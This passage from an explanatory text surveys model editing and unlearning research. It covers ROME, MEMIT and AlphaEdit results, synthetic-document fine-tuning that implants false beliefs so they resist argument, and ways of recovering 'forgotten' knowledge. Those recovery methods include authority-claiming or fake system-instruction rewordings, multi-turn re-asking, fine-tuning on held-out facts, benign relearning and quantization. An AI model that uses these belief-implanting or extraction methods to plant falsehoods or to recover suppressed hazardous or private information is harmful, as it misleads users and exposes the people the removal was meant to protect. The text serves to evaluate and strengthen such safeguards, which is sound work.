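ROME's success seemed to support the idea that a developer can find where a network stores a fact and replace it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, used ROME to edit it at various layers and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found more information about the fact.

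At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

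They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the network has gathered in other layers. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the developer found the old fact, let alone removed it. This fits with what Hochman and colleagues found, that models often have a second route to the same answer. Tracing helped show that edits work best at the last token of the subject's name, and it may still correctly describe where information flows. But developers can't use it to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

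### Consequences that fail to follow

When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changed leagues and countries, so a model edited to give his new team should change those answers too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of such consequences from 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes to older ones. Each edit came with about 19 to 27 questions on average. They counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model could already state the relevant facts correctly before the edit.

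One example edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores below are ROME's averages on GPT-2 XL across all the edits.

| What the question tests | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
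| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

Across all models, the methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, which raised those averages.

The last row is surprising because ROME seemed very precise in its own tests. Those tests checked similar subjects, while this one checked other facts about the same subject. ROME replaces the layer's entire output for a subject's key, and only the completions of "Prince is a" help preserve the rest of what the model knew about Prince, so other facts about Prince can easily get lost.

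Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. In at least 68% of them, the model gave a new wrong answer, wrote unrelated text or replied with something like "unknown", rather than giving its old answer. These edits had therefore disturbed related knowledge without correcting it. Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently, perhaps because more facts depend on them. With ROME on GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

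A much simpler method is to leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". On LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average.

Later work has not solved the problem for edited weights. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as questions require more reasoning steps, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging kind. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) finds that edited models still do significantly worse on questions about connected facts than on questions about the edited fact itself.

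### Tests that give away the answer

Even on direct questions, the published success rates were too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model got wrong. On Llama 2 7B, the edited models answered 38.5% of these correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

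Most of the difference came from how the tests worked. Earlier researchers typically used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before asking for the second word. The test also stops the model after as many tokens as the correct answer contains, so it doesn't check what the model would have written next.

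Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time in tests of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
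| Another model judges the whole answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last change made the greatest difference. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered a different question with "April 1st" but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The final row describes what a user would see, but it somewhat understates how many facts the edits had inserted, because a developer could cut off simple repetition with a filter.

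### Decline after many edits

A company that corrects its model every week can't make all its edits in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made edits to GPT-J one after another. The model gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then collapsed. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but MEMIT increasingly affected facts that nobody had edited.

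Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Under their realistic conditions, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three, and MEMIT's to 0.2% or less. Simple fine-tuning did best, with an average of 40.5%, but Llama 2 then answered only 7.2% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE, which stores edits in separate modules, preserved unrelated answers perfectly, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

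MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method exceeded 30% in the batch tests with 1,000 edits. MEMIT's score of 98.9% after 10,000 edits is much higher because it came from a test that only compared the probabilities of two answers.

AlphaEdit, which was not among the six methods, seems to last better. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with ROME and MEMIT on two groups of facts. The ranges below cover the results for both groups, and the last column shows whether a model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

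| Method | Success after 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits | Use in reasoning after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78–83% | 51–68% | 0–6% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 66–85% | 72–80% | 62–70% | 9–10% |
| AlphaEdit | 75–86% | 83% | 79–84% | 15% |

AlphaEdit largely prevented the collapse, at least up to 100 edits. But it scored only 10–11% on reasoning even after a single edit, so protecting the model's old knowledge does not connect the new fact to that knowledge.

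### Fine-tuning on invented documents

A model normally learns a fact from many texts that state, explain or assume it. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. The developer uses a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true, then fine-tunes the target model on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting. They used 24 false statements, implanting most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news items, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

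For each statement, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world where it was true and generated 40,000 documents from that description. They put a marker in front of each document, mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations. For the prompting method, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one.

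They then measured "belief depth", meaning how widely a model applies the fact, whether it abandons the fact under pressure, and whether its internal signals resemble those for true statements. One false statement was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test it, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. All three answers should change if ovens run hotter.

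Prompting and synthetic documents both passed most of these tests, while AlphaEdit did poorly. But prompting failed too when the researchers pressed the model to doubt the false fact. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false fact and often argued back. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in tests on Qwen3-32B.

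The method was weaker for absurd statements. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, so an implanted fact can determine a model's answers without being stored in the same way as a true one. The ones they missed included all the events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible earlier ones.

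The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to replace one object with another. The researchers had to split each description into single-sentence edits, and the models may have failed because those edits didn't fit together. But real corrections often have several parts, so this weakness matters in practice.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines training on documents with prompting. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with the fact stated in the system prompt, to teach the model to treat facts stated there as true. This works better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still stops accepting the fact when a user argues with it over several turns. Training on 10,000 documents about one fact, without stating it in the prompt, produces a more stable belief.

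### Choosing how to correct a fact

The prompt is usually the best place to correct a fact that changes often, such as a price or the holder of an office. The developer can update the correction immediately without damaging the weights, and the model handles the consequences of the new fact better than after a direct edit. If there are too many corrections to include every time, a search program can select the relevant ones for each question. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a system, which adds worked examples to the prompt without changing the weights. The correction is lost whenever someone runs the model without the added text.

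Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is better when the correction has to be in the weights and the model must apply it in many kinds of task. A true fact newer than the training data should be among the easiest to add, since the most plausible statements worked best in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. But 40,000 documents is a lot of text for one correction, and a mistake in them would be hard to correct later by arguing with the model.

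Direct editing makes most sense for a few isolated facts in a model that the developer can't easily fine-tune or prompt. The developer should keep the original weights so that, when new corrections arrive, they can apply the old and new ones together in one batch instead of editing a model that earlier edits have already disturbed. Before releasing the edited model, they should test it by having it write complete answers to questions about the consequences of each edit and about other facts about the same subject.

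Editing is poorly suited to removing a whole field such as virology, and is also a risky way to protect Keller's privacy. A developer could edit the model to give her new address, or an invented one, but the old address might still be in the weights. Until tests show otherwise, the developer should assume that the edit has only suppressed the old address.

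## Testing removal by asking questions

The simplest way to check whether a model has forgotten something is to ask it. The tester leaves the weights alone and examines only the model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to answers the tester has written. This takes little computation, but a model can answer wrongly even when it still has the knowledge.

### How the usual scores work

Many tests score a written answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the answer shares with the correct answer in the same order. If the correct answer is "Her father was a florist" and the model writes "Her father was a plumber", four of the five words match, so the score is 0.8 even though the occupation is wrong. "He sold flowers" would score 0 even though it is essentially right, because it shares no words with the correct answer.

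TOFU's forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model, uses probabilities instead. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester has a reworded correct answer and several wrong answers in the same form, and computes

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

after adjusting each probability for the answer's length. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.09 on average, a ratio of 0.1. A retrained model might give them 0.2 and 0.18, a ratio of 0.9. A ratio of 5 would also be suspicious, because a model that avoids the correct answer this strongly still reveals which one it is.

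The tester computes the ratio for every question with both models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the cutoff where the number of ratios below it differs most between the models. If the gap is largest at 0.7, with 14 of 40 ratios below it for the unlearned model and 9 of 40 for the retrained one, the gap is 5 questions. Forget quality is the p-value for that gap.

| Largest gap, out of 40 questions | Forget quality |
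|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.054 |
| 13 | 0.029 |

A model can therefore have a gap of 12 questions in 40 and still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so passing doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

The test also doesn't match the ratios by question. The retrained model may favour the correct answer about an author's gender by luck, while the unlearned model favours the correct answer about her father's job because it has retained that fact. If the two ratios are equal, swapping them does not change forget quality. The score also covers only one wording of each question.

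Model utility, TOFU's other score, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, as Lizzo and Heck explain, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48. Researchers still use these measures. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports ROUGE-L, forget quality and model utility for its new method.

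Testers need to compare any score with that of a model that never learned the material. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained on all of TOFU's authors had a leakage score of 98.25% on direct questions about the forget set. A model retrained without that set still scored 23.75%, because some answers are easy to guess and some wrong answers share wording with the correct one. Unlearning aims to match the retrained model, so a score of 0% would overshoot the target.

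### Multiple-choice questions and written answers

WMDP's usual score depends only on which of a question's four options the model rates highest. If an unlearning method made a model prefer option D on every question, the model would score about 25%, the same as guessing, even if it could still explain the correct answers in its own words.

Fan and colleagues therefore also asked their unlearned models for written answers. They scored these by entailment, which measures whether an answer is factually consistent with the original model's correct answer. They put sample answers in the prompt so that a model wouldn't fail just for using the wrong form.

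RMU and NPO had done equally well on multiple choice, but their entailment scores were far apart. Models trained with NPO and other methods related to gradient ascent generally revealed less in their written answers. But NPO's low score is not good evidence of removal, because a model that still had the knowledge would also score low if it answered with meaningless characters.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a method look worse than it is. Models that Fan and colleagues trained to refuse kept fairly high multiple-choice scores, but their written answers varied widely in how much they revealed, with DPO revealing the least. A model that has learned to decline a question can still pick the right letter when the test only compares the scores it gives to the four options.

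An Anthropic study supports the same conclusion, according to a summary by the business site Inc. Russia. It tested 23 versions of models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. Standard tests suggested the knowledge was almost gone, but 14 of the versions still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they had once been able to answer.

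### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

How much can a determined questioner get out of a model with a high forget quality? Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. The paper appeared in August 2026, and Microsoft Research presented it that November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which makes the old answer less likely and a plausible alternative more likely. The other two change only the input. SPUL adds a few trained lists of numbers, and ICUL adds worked examples, including one that gives a wrong answer to the question.

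| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors removed | Forget quality, 20 authors removed | Recovery rate, 2 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

For the recovery test, a second model reworded each of the 40 questions about the two authors in eight ways, such as role-play or a hypothetical, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

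Rewordings that claimed authority or posed as system instructions worked best, with recovery rates of 82.5% to 90%, while multiple-choice versions worked least well, at 45% to 70%. Rewordings that asked for the answer directly succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so the high rates did not depend on an elaborate disguise. The removal methods also leaked on different questions, so a tester can't assume that questions that expose one method will expose another.

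These rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. The study gives no recovery rate for a model that never learned about the authors, and its judge made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted seven of the ten as recoveries, but two of those contained none of the correct answer. One of these two gave the wrong profession for both of an author's parents, in a sentence worded much like the correct one. The judge's scores correlated closely with ROUGE-L (0.924), but ROUGE-L also rewards shared wording.

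Some correct answers were also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Other correct answers are harder to attribute to guessing. After AltPO, the model still answered correctly that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After NPO, it reproduced a 27-word sentence about another author's parents word for word.

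So the study shows that a model can score high on forget quality and still retain facts it was meant to forget, but it does not show that three-quarters of those facts survived. It also tested recovery on only one small model and two authors.

Translating the questions into seven languages recovered much less. Only 33 of 1,116 responses, or 2.95%, had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. ROUGE-L is a doubtful measure here because it is based on word overlap, and a correct answer in Arabic may share no words with an English one.

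### Asking again

People often question a model's answer or ask for another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested what unlearned knowledge these ordinary follow-ups recover, using WMDP's biology questions and two models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B.

In one test, the model was asked to reconsider its answer without being told whether it was right. In another, if its first answer was wrong, the model was told so and chose again from the remaining three options. The results for Llama were as follows:

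| Version of Llama 3 8B | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Correct after removal of a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% |

The last column covers only questions the model first got wrong. The original model scores low there because it had missed mainly the hard ones.

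Gradient ascent and NPO had reduced the first answers to the level of guessing, yet most of the knowledge was still available at the second attempt. Pan and Wang's results on MMLU suggest that the apparent loss of biology knowledge was partly due to general damage to the model. Both methods had reduced Llama's MMLU score from 57% to between 25% and 28%, so they had made it worse at answering multiple-choice questions on any subject.

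RMU held up much better, though Pan and Wang don't take this as proof of removal. When they told the RMU model that its answer was wrong but left that answer among the options, it changed its answer only 18% of the time. The other methods produced the same rigidity at larger learning rates. Less knowledge came back, but the models also stopped responding to corrections. When a model ignores the follow-up, the tester learns little about what it knows.

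An earlier conversation had a smaller effect. After several questions with feedback, the NPO version of Llama scored between 29% and 32% on biology, compared with 25% without them. The score rose even when the conversation had been about sociology, so the biology facts in the feedback can't fully explain the increase. Zephyr's score rose mainly after multiple-choice conversations.

### Asking through related facts

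A model that no longer states someone's nationality may still name the continent their country is in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with questions built from real-world facts and the Harry Potter books. The questions cover six forms of reasoning, while most earlier benchmarks used only chains, in which one fact leads to the next.

They also use the term "forget quality", but define it as the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning. A fall of 100% would mean the model got every question wrong. The results for NPO show how much this percentage depends on the form of the question.

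| Form of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9% | 28.4% | 58.9% |
| Chain of facts | 60.6% | 25.3% | 65.9% |
| Backwards from a consequence that is false | 26.8% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Elimination of other possibilities | 31.4% | 4.7% | 15.9% |

On Llama, NPO removed most of the correct answers to direct questions but only about a quarter of those to questions that required reasoning backwards. No single form of question was the hardest to block for every model and method, so a tester has to try several.

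Elimination questions may help a model guess an answer it never knew, because they rule out other possibilities. Nobody has a model retrained without facts like these to use as a baseline. A fair comparison would include similar questions about facts the model can't have learned.

### Harmless knowledge that disappears too

A method can also remove too much. As the results for RMU showed, an average MMLU score can hide damage to knowledge close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how similar the model's internal signals for each retained text were to its signals for the forget set. The more similar they were, the more the model's answers changed after unlearning.

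So testers need questions about topics closely related to the deleted one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* samples 30 facts for each deleted fact, all within three steps of it in a network of connected facts. *PreUnlearn* (2026) scores unseen passages close to the forget set separately from passages in other fields. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) has a language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If a forbidden text explains how to mix two chemicals, some of the questions might be about mixing ingredients for a cake. The unlearned model has to write out its answers, because multiple-choice questions may overstate how much it has kept.

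Other failures appear only when the prompt mentions the removed subject. *RA²* (2026) puts a WMDP question before an unrelated, harmless one and finds that methods that preserve MMLU scores can fail in this setting. In an extreme case reported by Pan and Wang, the RMU version of Llama scored 23% on MMLU after a conversation about WMDP's biology questions, compared with 55% without the conversation and about 61% after one about sociology. A student who mentioned a virus early in a conversation might get useless answers to all later questions.

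A tester can also put the deleted fact back in the prompt and ask for it. A model retrained without the fact could read it there. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), models treated with five of the six unlearning methods failed to answer correctly on TOFU even when the prompt contained the answer. This is excess forgetting if the fact comes from an author's biography, but a developer may want the model to fail if the prompt contains instructions for culturing a pathogen.

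The damage may also reach subjects with no obvious connection to the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to superposition, the overlap between features in a network. They count two entities, such as people or brands, as overlapping if the model's signals for them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in some layer, after correcting for what nearly all signals share. A similarity of 1 means two signals point in the same direction. If two signals are equally long and have a similarity of 0.9, a rank-one weight change (the simplest kind) aimed at one entity's signal has 90% as much effect on the other entity.

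In experiments on three fields of knowledge and two families of models, removing a model's knowledge of one entity also damaged its knowledge of others. The model often still answered questions about those other entities fluently, but wrongly. A developer who tests only the requested entity would miss this damage and record a success. Someone could also request the removal of one entity in order to damage the model's knowledge of another. Comparing the model's internal signals before unlearning can help identify which entities to test.

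### A minimum set of question tests

The following tests check for the failures that researchers have already found. They work better for testing the removal of facts and fields of knowledge than the removal of a single document, which requires a comparison with a retrained model.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Direct questions with written answers, each repeated many times | Knowledge that multiple choice or a single answer misses |
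| Multiple choice with the options shuffled, then with the model's first wrong choice removed | A preference for one letter, or a damaged answer format |
| Rewordings, translations and persistent attempts to get around the unlearning | Forgetting tied to one wording |
| Requests to reconsider, and questions late in a conversation | Knowledge that returns at the second attempt |
| Questions that lead to the fact through several kinds of reasoning | A fact that the model can still work out |
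| Written answers about neighbouring subjects, with and without a mention of the removed one | Harmless knowledge lost |
| Mathematics, following instructions and other general tasks | A model that seems to forget because it no longer works |

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) adds prompts that mention both a person the model should forget and one it should remember, to test removal and preservation together.

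Asking the same question many times matters because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If it gives Maria Keller's address in 2% of its answers, a tester who asks once will probably miss it, while one who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Qian and colleagues include repeated sampling among their recovery methods.

Each result also needs a baseline. If no retrained model exists, the tester can ask the same kinds of questions about comparable people or facts that the model can't have learned, and see how often the judge counts a guess as a leak. A person should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it marked the response as safe.

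A test with more questions can support a stronger claim that the information is gone. If the model reveals none of it in answer to 40 independent questions, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 questions, the limit is 1%. These limits assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask, so they don't apply to an attacker who chooses questions deliberately.

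If a model passes, its developer can say that, with these kinds of questions and this much effort, it revealed Keller's address no more often than a model that had never learned it. The developer can also say that the model still answered the neighbouring questions. That may be enough if people can reach the model only through the company's own service. But the test doesn't show that the address is gone from the weights, and someone who downloads the model might recover it by fine-tuning.

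## Testing removal by further training, and making it last

A tester can fine-tune the model before an attacker does, to see whether the removed knowledge comes back. If it returns with less training than a model would need to learn it for the first time, the unlearning only suppressed it.

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and counts the steps until the old answers come back. But fine-tuning on a text that gives Maria Keller's address also teaches the address, so a correct answer afterwards may show only that the model has learned it again. The number of steps is also hard to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, such tests lack a reliable baseline. If the answers return after 50 steps, the tester can't tell whether that is fast.

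### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid both problems by testing the model on facts that the fine-tuning never mentions. The developer unlearns a large set of unrelated facts, and the tester randomly splits them into two groups, T and V. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and asks about V. Since nothing in T reveals the answers in V, any that the model recovers must still have been in the weights. This can work because unlearning often suppresses a whole kind of answer at once, so fine-tuning on some of the facts makes the others accessible again.

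Suppose a developer makes a model forget the addresses of 100 villagers. A tester fine-tunes it on 80 of the addresses, then asks four-option questions about the other 20, including Keller's. The tester does the same with the original model and with a model that never saw any of the addresses.

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning, out of 20 | Correct after fine-tuning on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
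| Original | 18 | 18 |
| Unlearned | 5 | 16 |
| Never saw the addresses | 5 | 6 |

Deeb and Roger summarise such results with

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

where both models have been through the same fine-tuning. Here the rate is 16/18, or 89%. The model that never saw the addresses would have a rate of 6/18, or 33%, because it sometimes guesses right, so even perfect removal wouldn't bring the rate down to zero. Measured from that floor, the unlearned model recovered 10 of a possible 12 answers, or 83%.

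The third model's score also shows whether the facts are unrelated. If the village numbered its houses in alphabetical order of surname, the 80 addresses would help any model work out the other 20, and the third model's score would rise too.

The formal standard behind this test is that the unlearned weights should reveal nothing about the answer:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Keller had lived at number 16 instead of 14, unlearning should have produced the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Accuracy on V roughly estimates this mutual information.

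In the main experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep by no more than 5%.

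Every recovery rate was at least 88%. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the dates.

Like the 89% in the village, the 88% includes some lucky guesses, and nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that never saw these facts to compare it with. But the researchers could make that comparison for a fourth set, birthdays they had invented at random. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T, so the fine-tuning itself revealed little about the answers in V.

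The birthdays were also easier to remove. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to that of the model without the birthdays. After RMU, it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tried only one set of this kind, but TOFU and MUSE also teach a model its facts through fine-tuning, so a method may do well on those benchmarks and fail to remove knowledge from the original training.

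To check that their test could detect hidden facts, the researchers taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, so they knew where the facts were stored. The model got 98% of the birthdays right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the weights that stored them were unchanged. Fine-tuning on T quickly raised that accuracy to 83%.

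A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the rest if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that don't help predict one another, so it can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming.

### What quick relearning proves

A model might relearn virology quickly because it still knows the rest of biology, much as a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese faster than most people, so quick relearning alone doesn't show that any virology remained. This is a serious problem for tests that fine-tune a model on a whole field or skill and measure how fast it improves. It matters little for tests that use held-out facts, because a model can't work out something like a stranger's address from general knowledge.

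Researchers can settle this by running the same fine-tuning on a model that has the related knowledge but never learned the removed skill. If both models improve at the same pace, related knowledge is enough to explain the speed. If the unlearned model improves faster, the original training must have left something useful in its weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using language models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost exactly.

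Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as fast as the oracle, while the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

Related knowledge can't explain this difference, because all three models behaved almost identically in both languages before the fine-tuning. In these experiments, at least, quick relearning came from what the earlier training had left in the model. Yet under a definition of unlearning that compares only models' answers, the formerly bilingual student had forgotten Korean almost completely.

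The student may have kept only some internal features that help it read Korean, rather than whole words or grammar rules. This distinction matters little for a dangerous skill, because either way an attacker would need less text to restore it. It matters more for someone's address, where the held-out facts are a more direct test of what remains.

Testers rarely have an oracle for a large model, but they can sometimes build one at a smaller scale. The SGTM experiment on Wikipedia included models trained on filtered data, and comparing RMU with them showed that it had left much of the biology knowledge in place.

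### Knowledge that returns by accident

Removed knowledge can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. A company may fine-tune an unlearned model on its own harmless documents and find that the model can again produce the removed information. Researchers call this benign relearning.

Many of them assumed that it happens when the new text is about a similar topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentences matter more. They unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama 2 7B model and checked whether it could still give the authors' full names. A typical question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

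- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, or
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the unlearned ones.

Training on the second set brought back far more names than training on the first with all three unlearning methods, even though only the first set contained the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the first set restored nothing, while the second restored names within a few updates. Since the second set did not contain these names, they must have come from the model's weights.

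To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues count the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer sentence

"Keller lives at 14 Mill Lane" and "Bowman lives at 92 Park Lane" are each 28 characters long and differ in 12 of them, so their similarity is 1 − 12/28, or 0.57. In the experiment, the set about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the unlearned questions, compared with 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

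This probably happened because unlearning had acted on the wrong words. The answers all began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author", and unlearning lowered the probability of this phrase more than that of the names. Fine-tuning on sentences of the same form restored the phrase, and the model then produced the names again.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found that further training on text closer to the erased topic restored more of the erased knowledge. But its sets of text differed in size, and each model made a fixed number of passes through its set, so models trained on larger sets received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on every set and took the best result from any point in training, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about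 as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters.

The evidence for sentence form as the explanation is strongest on TOFU, whose questions follow unusually rigid patterns. On WMDP, the similarity scores of BLUR's sets ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22, so they give it weak support. Still, the finding poses a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company could screen their data for the names of people whose information it has removed, but it could hardly reject every customer whose data contains ordinary questions in a familiar form.

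It also suggests an easy precaution: rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. When GPT-4o did the rewording, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to keep the names from returning, however long the relearning continued. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so the model kept more of its other knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewording.

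### Rounding the weights

A user can undo some unlearning without training the model. People often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, to fit a model on a cheaper computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that developed NPO, tested how this affects models after unlearning.

With N bits, a simple version of the method rounds every weight to a multiple of

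step = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

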